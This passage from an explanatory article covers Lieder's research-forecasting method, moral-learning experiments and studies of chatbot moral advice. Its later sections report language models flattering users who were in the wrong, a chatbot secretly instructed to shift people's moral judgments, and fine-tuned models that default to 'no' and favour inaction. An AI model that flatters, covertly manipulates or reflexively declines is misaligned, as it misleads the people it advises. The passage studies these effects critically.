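In Lieder's July simulations of single research projects, research could be justified even if new programmes were on average half as cost-effective as the best existing one, as long as they varied enough. With a standard deviation equal to 20% of the best programme's cost-effectiveness, a project had a 0.6% chance of beating it, and research was 0.2 times as cost-effective as the programme. With a standard deviation of 35%, the chance rose to 7.7% and the ratio to 3.2. These figures assume that the cost-effectiveness of new programmes follows a bell curve. If a few are far better than the rest, the ratios become 1.7 and 9.3.

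The estimate for prosocial behaviour already used a more pessimistic average than Marshall's, at 24 hours, or 27% of the 88-hour benchmark. The result was still favourable because the standard deviation was about 60% of the benchmark. Better historical data on averages would therefore help less than evidence on how often new programmes are exceptional.

### Forecasting a project that had already finished

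Lieder turned these sketches into a more general method in *Cost-effectiveness analysis for everything*, a series of posts from April and May 2023. The models were written in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities, so that other people could reuse the parts. The unit was now the well-being-adjusted life year (WELLBY), equal in these posts to roughly 1,000 hours of happiness.

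Lieder first estimated the effect of advertising Baumsteiger's existing programme widely. Each person who finished it would perform about 55 extra kind acts over a lifetime. These would produce 13 hours of happiness for that person and 40 for the people they helped, at a cost of $4.32.

| Use of the money | Estimated WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| StrongMinds (group therapy) | 90 |
| Best deworming charities | 43.6 |
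| Against Malaria Foundation (bednets) | 39 |
| Baumsteiger's programme | 24.5 |
| GiveDirectly (cash transfers) | 5 |

On average, the programme does worse than the best charities. Its range runs from slightly harmful to about 88, and in the model it has a little over a 5% chance of beating StrongMinds. The figure of 55 acts also depends on an extrapolation. It amounts to roughly three months at the programme's initial effect of about 0.6 extra acts a day, but Baumsteiger's last measurement came after one month.

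For a finished research project, the method estimates how good the resulting programme is, how much money it could absorb and whether it deserves a larger trial, and then divides the expected gain by what the research cost. Baumsteiger had developed the programme in eight months for about $43,000, mostly the cost of her own time. Lieder calculated that a trial with 1,200 participants would be worthwhile and that the project's expected value was about 320,000 WELLBYs, or some 7.5 per research dollar. (The April post gives 9.2 per dollar and rates the project at 130 times StrongMinds, while the May post gives 7.5.)

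This is an estimate of what the project might yet achieve. Lieder noted that a trial would most likely show the programme to be less cost-effective than StrongMinds, in which case the project's value might fall almost to zero. Donors might also ignore a good result. If there were only a 10% chance that they would act on it, the project would be 4.4 times as cost-effective as StrongMinds.

The method predicts the value of a project that has not yet begun from data on similar projects. Lieder tested it on Baumsteiger's project, using only data from before that project began. Thirty results from previous programmes suggested an effect of about 0.26 standard deviations on prosocial behaviour, which would halve in about 500 days. Grants for comparable projects suggested a cost of $340,000. The forecast was 35 WELLBYs per dollar, with a more than 50% chance that the project would produce nothing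 of value.

Lieder called the forecast surprisingly accurate because 35 and 7.5 differ by less than a factor of ten. Both numbers are estimates from his own models, which use the same method to work out how far a programme could spread and what it would cost to advertise. Nobody had measured how much happiness the programme produced. The two models could give broadly similar answers even if both were far too high.

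The forecast also contains an unexplained discrepancy. It equates 270 million hours of happiness with 8 million WELLBYs, but at the rate used elsewhere in the series, those hours would equal only about 260,000 WELLBYs. Dividing 260,000 by $340,000 gives about 0.8 WELLBYs per dollar, which is between eight and nine times as cost-effective as StrongMinds rather than several hundred times.

### Which average should a funder use?

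A reader named Stan objected to the quantity that the method forecasts. Lieder calculates the ratio of benefit to cost for each possible outcome and then averages the ratios. Stan argued that funders should instead divide the expected benefit by the expected cost.

Suppose two projects would each produce one unit of benefit. The first is equally likely to cost $1 or $10, and the second is equally likely to cost $1 or $10,000. Their average benefit-to-cost ratios are almost the same, at 0.55 and 0.50, because the $1 outcome accounts for most of each average. Dividing the benefit by the expected cost instead gives 0.18 per dollar for the first project and 0.0002 for the second. A funder who has promised to pay the full bill should clearly avoid the second.

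Lieder replied that the right measure depends on the decision. Someone who gives a fixed sum to an organization that turns each dollar into an uncertain amount of good should use the average ratio. Someone who must pay for a whole project, whatever it costs, should take the expected benefit and subtract the good that the expected cost would have done elsewhere. The distinction is fair, but many research projects are closer to the second case, since a half-finished study may be worth nothing. The choice makes only a moderate difference to the forecast of Baumsteiger's project, where dividing 8 million WELLBYs by $340,000 gives about 24 per dollar instead of 35. Lieder offered to rerun the analysis with Stan's measure.

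### What became of the method

Lieder wanted to test the method on at least ten more projects before funders relied on it, and to check whether different teams using it would reach similar estimates. Neither test seems to have been done. Lieder's list of forum posts has nothing on the method after 8 May 2023, and no funder appears to have adopted it. In the comments on the series, Lieder reported that the University of California was offering Baumsteiger's programme to students with adverse childhood experiences. But the university was paying for it as a mental health service, without a control group, so nobody could tell from its use there how much of any improvement was due to the programme.

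Other evidence suggests that people can forecast research results but tend toward the kind of optimism that Michael criticized. *Forecasting Social Science*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines 53,298 forecasts about 100 social science projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. If the same holds for Lieder's method, it might help a funder rank projects even though its absolute figures are too high. It would be less useful for deciding between research and an existing charity, because that comparison depends on the absolute figures.

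The Research Priorities Project continued after the forum posts. Lieder, Izzy Gainsburg and the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson spoke about choosing research topics at the *MetaScience Symposium on Identifying Impactful Research Topics* in May 2023, and the Rational Altruism Lab still listed the project as current in August 2026. In 2022, Lieder hoped for a ranked list of research topics with a cost-effectiveness estimate for each, but no such list seems to have appeared.

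## Moral learning and AI as a moral adviser, 2023 to 2026

At UCLA, Lieder has mainly studied how people make moral decisions and how experience changes the way they do so. In a moral dilemma, a person can follow a moral rule, such as "don't lie", or weigh the good and bad consequences of each option, which is called cost-benefit reasoning. Lieder's theory is that people learn by trial and error which of these strategies to trust. If he is right, helping people draw better lessons from past decisions could improve their future ones, and his lab plans to develop a chatbot for this.

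### Learning from how decisions turn out

Maier, Cheung and Lieder published the theory in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2026). Lieder outlined the evidence in a talk that June. According to the talk's abstract (*Learning How to Make Moral Decisions*, UC Irvine, 2026), participants in four experiments came to rely more on whichever strategy had led to consequences they considered morally better.

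Such learning can strengthen either strategy. If someone tells a white lie to spare a friend's feelings and the lie later humiliates the friend, they will trust honesty more next time. They will trust it less if being honest ends a friendship.

People also seem to apply what they learned to new situations. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues describe a 2024 manuscript by Maier, Cheung and Lieder in which learning affected people's choices in other dilemmas and, in a separate experiment, a real donation decision. This suggests that participants learned more than which button to press.

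The theory adapts reinforcement learning, a standard account in AI and psychology of how people, animals and machines learn from reward. The options are usually actions, but here they are strategies. Each strategy has a value *Q*, which is how well the person expects it to turn out. In the version that Tahmasebi and colleagues use, an outcome *R* is +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and the person updates the value of the strategy they used:

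$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha(R - Q).$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far a single surprise changes the person's expectations.

In a 2025 study, Tahmasebi and colleagues tested whether people simply attribute an outcome to the strategy they used or also consider what caused it. In the experiment, 130 people each decided 125 times where to send a runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens. One track led to a reservoir, where an explosion would infect about 100 people and kill about two of them. The other track was closed, and the wagon would probably kill a colleague working there. The rules "do not kill" and "obey closure signs" favoured the reservoir, while cost-benefit reasoning favoured the closed track. In 30% of trials, a computer error sent the wagon the wrong way. On either track, chance determined whether anyone was harmed.

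The errors help distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose all values start at 0 and α is 0.5. A participant chooses the closed track, an error sends the wagon to the reservoir, and nobody is hurt. A model-free learner credits the strategy they used, so the value of cost-benefit reasoning rises to 0.5 and they choose the closed track again. A model-based learner credits the reservoir instead. Since the wagon goes where it is sent 70% of the time, the value of choosing the reservoir is now 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the value of choosing the closed track is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. This learner therefore switches to the rule.

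Participants showed some of both kinds of learning. When the computer had worked properly, they repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After a computer error, the outcome made no difference (88.6% and 88.7%), which would be expected if the two kinds of learning had opposite effects. The effect is small, since most people kept to their choice whatever happened. Tahmasebi and colleagues also acknowledge that, because the dilemma never changed, participants may have learned about the tracks or the keys instead of the strategies.

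The chance of a good outcome drifted at random during the experiment, so people were partly learning from luck. Outside the laboratory, someone may likewise learn to be reckless when a reckless decision happens to end well. Moral learning therefore doesn't by itself lead to more effective well-doing. Cost-benefit reasoning isn't always the better lesson either, because, as Tahmasebi and colleagues note, following rules can have better consequences where people often misjudge the effects of their actions.

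### Reflecting on the consequences people overlook

People can learn only from the consequences they notice. *Moral Reflection*, a project description from the Rational Altruism Lab, reports preliminary findings on which consequences people notice. The researchers used social dilemmas, in which a person's own interest, or their group's, conflicts with the wider good. Participants divided time or money between themselves or people close to them, such as their own employees, and more distant people, such as those in a faraway country. They then listed the consequences they had considered and rated how important each one was to them.

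The average altruism score was 41.32% of the score for the most altruistic option. Of the consequences people considered, 66% were about individuals and 97% were about the near future. The lab calls this striking, because improving many people's lives for a long time requires the opposite focus. However, the figures may partly reflect the dilemmas, since decisions about sharing out money often have mostly short-term effects. People may also have listed reasons to justify choices they had already made. And a manager who favours their own employees may be acting on a moral view that they owe those employees more, rather than overlooking other people.

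In the June 2026 talk, Lieder said that people who attend to how their actions have affected distant others learn to give them more consideration. People who attend mainly to the effects on their own group learn to become "more tribal", so experience can make someone less impartial. Spiteri and Lieder's hypothesis in *Cultivating compassion for distant others* adds the condition that people must also empathize with those they have affected.

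The lab proposes systematic reflection as a remedy. Its researchers have been testing an online survey that uses Socratic questions to help people work out the lessons of their past decisions for themselves. The approach builds on a 2023 study by Becker and colleagues, which the lab cites as evidence that systematic reflection speeds up and improves learning from experience. According to UC Irvine, guiding people through the most significant consequences of a past decision reduced the bias in their attention and made them more willing to help strangers in need. The abstract has no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much people changed or for how long.

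In a call for thesis students starting in autumn 2025 or later, the Rational Altruism Lab said it planned to develop a chatbot based on the survey. This would be a more specific version of the "digital companion" in the 2021 paper. The lab hopes a chatbot could foster moral growth, promote ethical leadership, improve institutional decisions and give young people a better moral education.

Such a chatbot wouldn't need to give advice, but its questions would still lead users in a particular direction. The stated aim of *Fostering Impartial Beneficence Through Systematic Moral Reflection*, a conference abstract by Lieder, Spiteri and colleagues (2024), is impartial beneficence, which means doing good without favouring those close to oneself. If Lieder is right that attention determines what people learn, whoever chooses the questions influences what users learn.

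### Biases in the moral advice of language models

Lieder has also helped document how unreliable chatbots can be when they give moral verdicts. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compares language models with people. The first of its four studies presented 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In nine of the dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the greater good, as in saving water during a drought. In the other thirteen, cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with moral rules, as in whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

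The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake, but in the moral dilemmas they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. A preregistered second study, with 474 people, confirmed this and found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" whatever the question.

The two biases can align or conflict. If an employee asks "Should I report my boss?", both favour the answer "no". If the employee asks "Should I keep quiet?", omission bias favours "yes", but the bias towards "no" favours telling them to speak up. The advice may therefore depend on how the employee phrases the question.

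Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday problems adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose to help others about half the time, whether helping required action or inaction. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required only inaction. Some of their apparent altruism may therefore be a preference for inaction. When a question was reworded to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no", people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

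In the fourth study, the team looked for the cause of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong biases. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence that chatbot training caused the biases in Llama, but weaker evidence about the other companies' models, because the team made no such comparison for them. Maier told Dolan that developers can't detect these biases just by asking people how much they like a model's answers, and need to test whether the answers are consistent.

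### How newer models do

The models in the 2025 paper are now old. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight other models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is ready to kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will act only if the driver says to, and the model is asked whether to tell the friend to proceed. In the second, the friend will act unless the driver objects, and the model is asked whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias.

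| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12 billion parameters) | 29.8% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8 billion) | 11.0% (70 billion) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27.4% (9 billion) | 16.5% (27 billion) |

The larger model did better in each family, though differences in training may also have contributed. GPT-4o mini showed the bias in 45.0% of pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only 6.3%, but it answered "yes" to both questions in another 22.7%, which is just as inconsistent. Lee and colleagues also tested five frontier models and again found more omission bias in their chosen scenarios than in random ones.

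These rates overstate how often the problem arises, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Across the eight models, the bias averaged about 30% on those scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full pool. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether newer models are still more biased than people. It also can't separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, because "no" means inaction in both versions of every question. A model that always answered "no" would therefore appear to have the largest possible omission bias.

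In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) report more favourable results. They used philosophers' lists of the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. When models wrote their own lists for 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 captured 88.0% of the philosophers' content and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89.0%. Their ordinary answers to the same dilemmas had scored only about 70%. The test may be rather easy, though, because a Llama model with just 3 billion parameters reached 81.2%.

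A model can be good at identifying what matters and still decide inconsistently. The small Llama 3.1 model captured 86.2% of the philosophers' content in Zhu and Lazar's test, but in nearly half of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, it chose inaction in both versions. This is mildly encouraging for Lieder's plan, because a chatbot that asks about consequences mainly needs to identify what matters and can leave the decision to the user.

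### Would asking questions be safer than giving verdicts?

Cheung and colleagues studied the models' advice but not its effect on people. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three studies on how people revise their judgments of everyday dilemmas. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but found the two equally persuasive. A model's past performance made no difference. Its advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

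These findings count mainly against a chatbot that gives verdicts. If people accept a recommendation without being persuaded by the reasons for it, a biased recommendation can mislead them even when they could have spotted the flaw. A chatbot that only asks questions makes no recommendation, unless its questions hint at the answer.

Flattery is a problem for both designs. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done. Given 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering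 one rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the candid one making people more willing to apologize.

Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Lieder's survey is meant to draw attention to the other people involved, so a chatbot that asked the survey's questions might counteract the effect. But one that asked only how the user had suffered could flatter the user without giving a verdict. Participants also rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. A chatbot that asks uncomfortable questions may therefore struggle to keep users, especially since most people in the self-improvement studies were not particularly interested in becoming more moral.

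*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the plan. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

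| Persuasive chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. But the persuasive chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way without persuasion. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check for this drift because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the manipulation, but they infer this from participants rating the two chatbots as similarly likeable and convincing. "Moral values" in the title is a strong term for ratings of particular acts. Opinions about how severely to punish the wrongdoers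 changed less consistently than those ratings.

If the result holds up, it also applies to chatbots that ask questions, because a conversation can steer someone without stating a verdict. Lieder's chatbot would also be meant to change people's moral outlook. It would differ from the one in Hong Kong if users knew about this aim and agreed to it, and if researchers checked that the questions didn't push everyone towards the same conclusion.

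### AI in Lieder's own writing

Lieder treats AI as a possible tool for reflection and as an adviser whose effects researchers need to study. He and his co-authors warn against "uncritical reliance" on language models' moral decisions and advice, and his lab offers students projects on how seeking such advice changes the way people resolve social dilemmas. In *Developing interventions for promoting prosocial behavior...*, the 2022 forum post, he lists misaligned advanced AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics as ways bad decisions could destroy humanity's future. He presents behavioural science as a way to improve those decisions, but does not discuss how to align an AI system.

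Other researchers want to build support for flourishing into AI systems themselves. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also design AI that supports human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe. Laukkonen's co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the paper discusses changes to training data, training methods and tests. Lieder instead starts from how people think and uses AI where it might help them. Both approaches could become paternalistic. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide which goals a system should pursue, and they distinguish guidance that a person has agreed to from goals that others impose. Under their principles, someone who puts family first could choose an AI that helps them do so, while Lieder's lab hopes that reflection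 will make that person more impartial.
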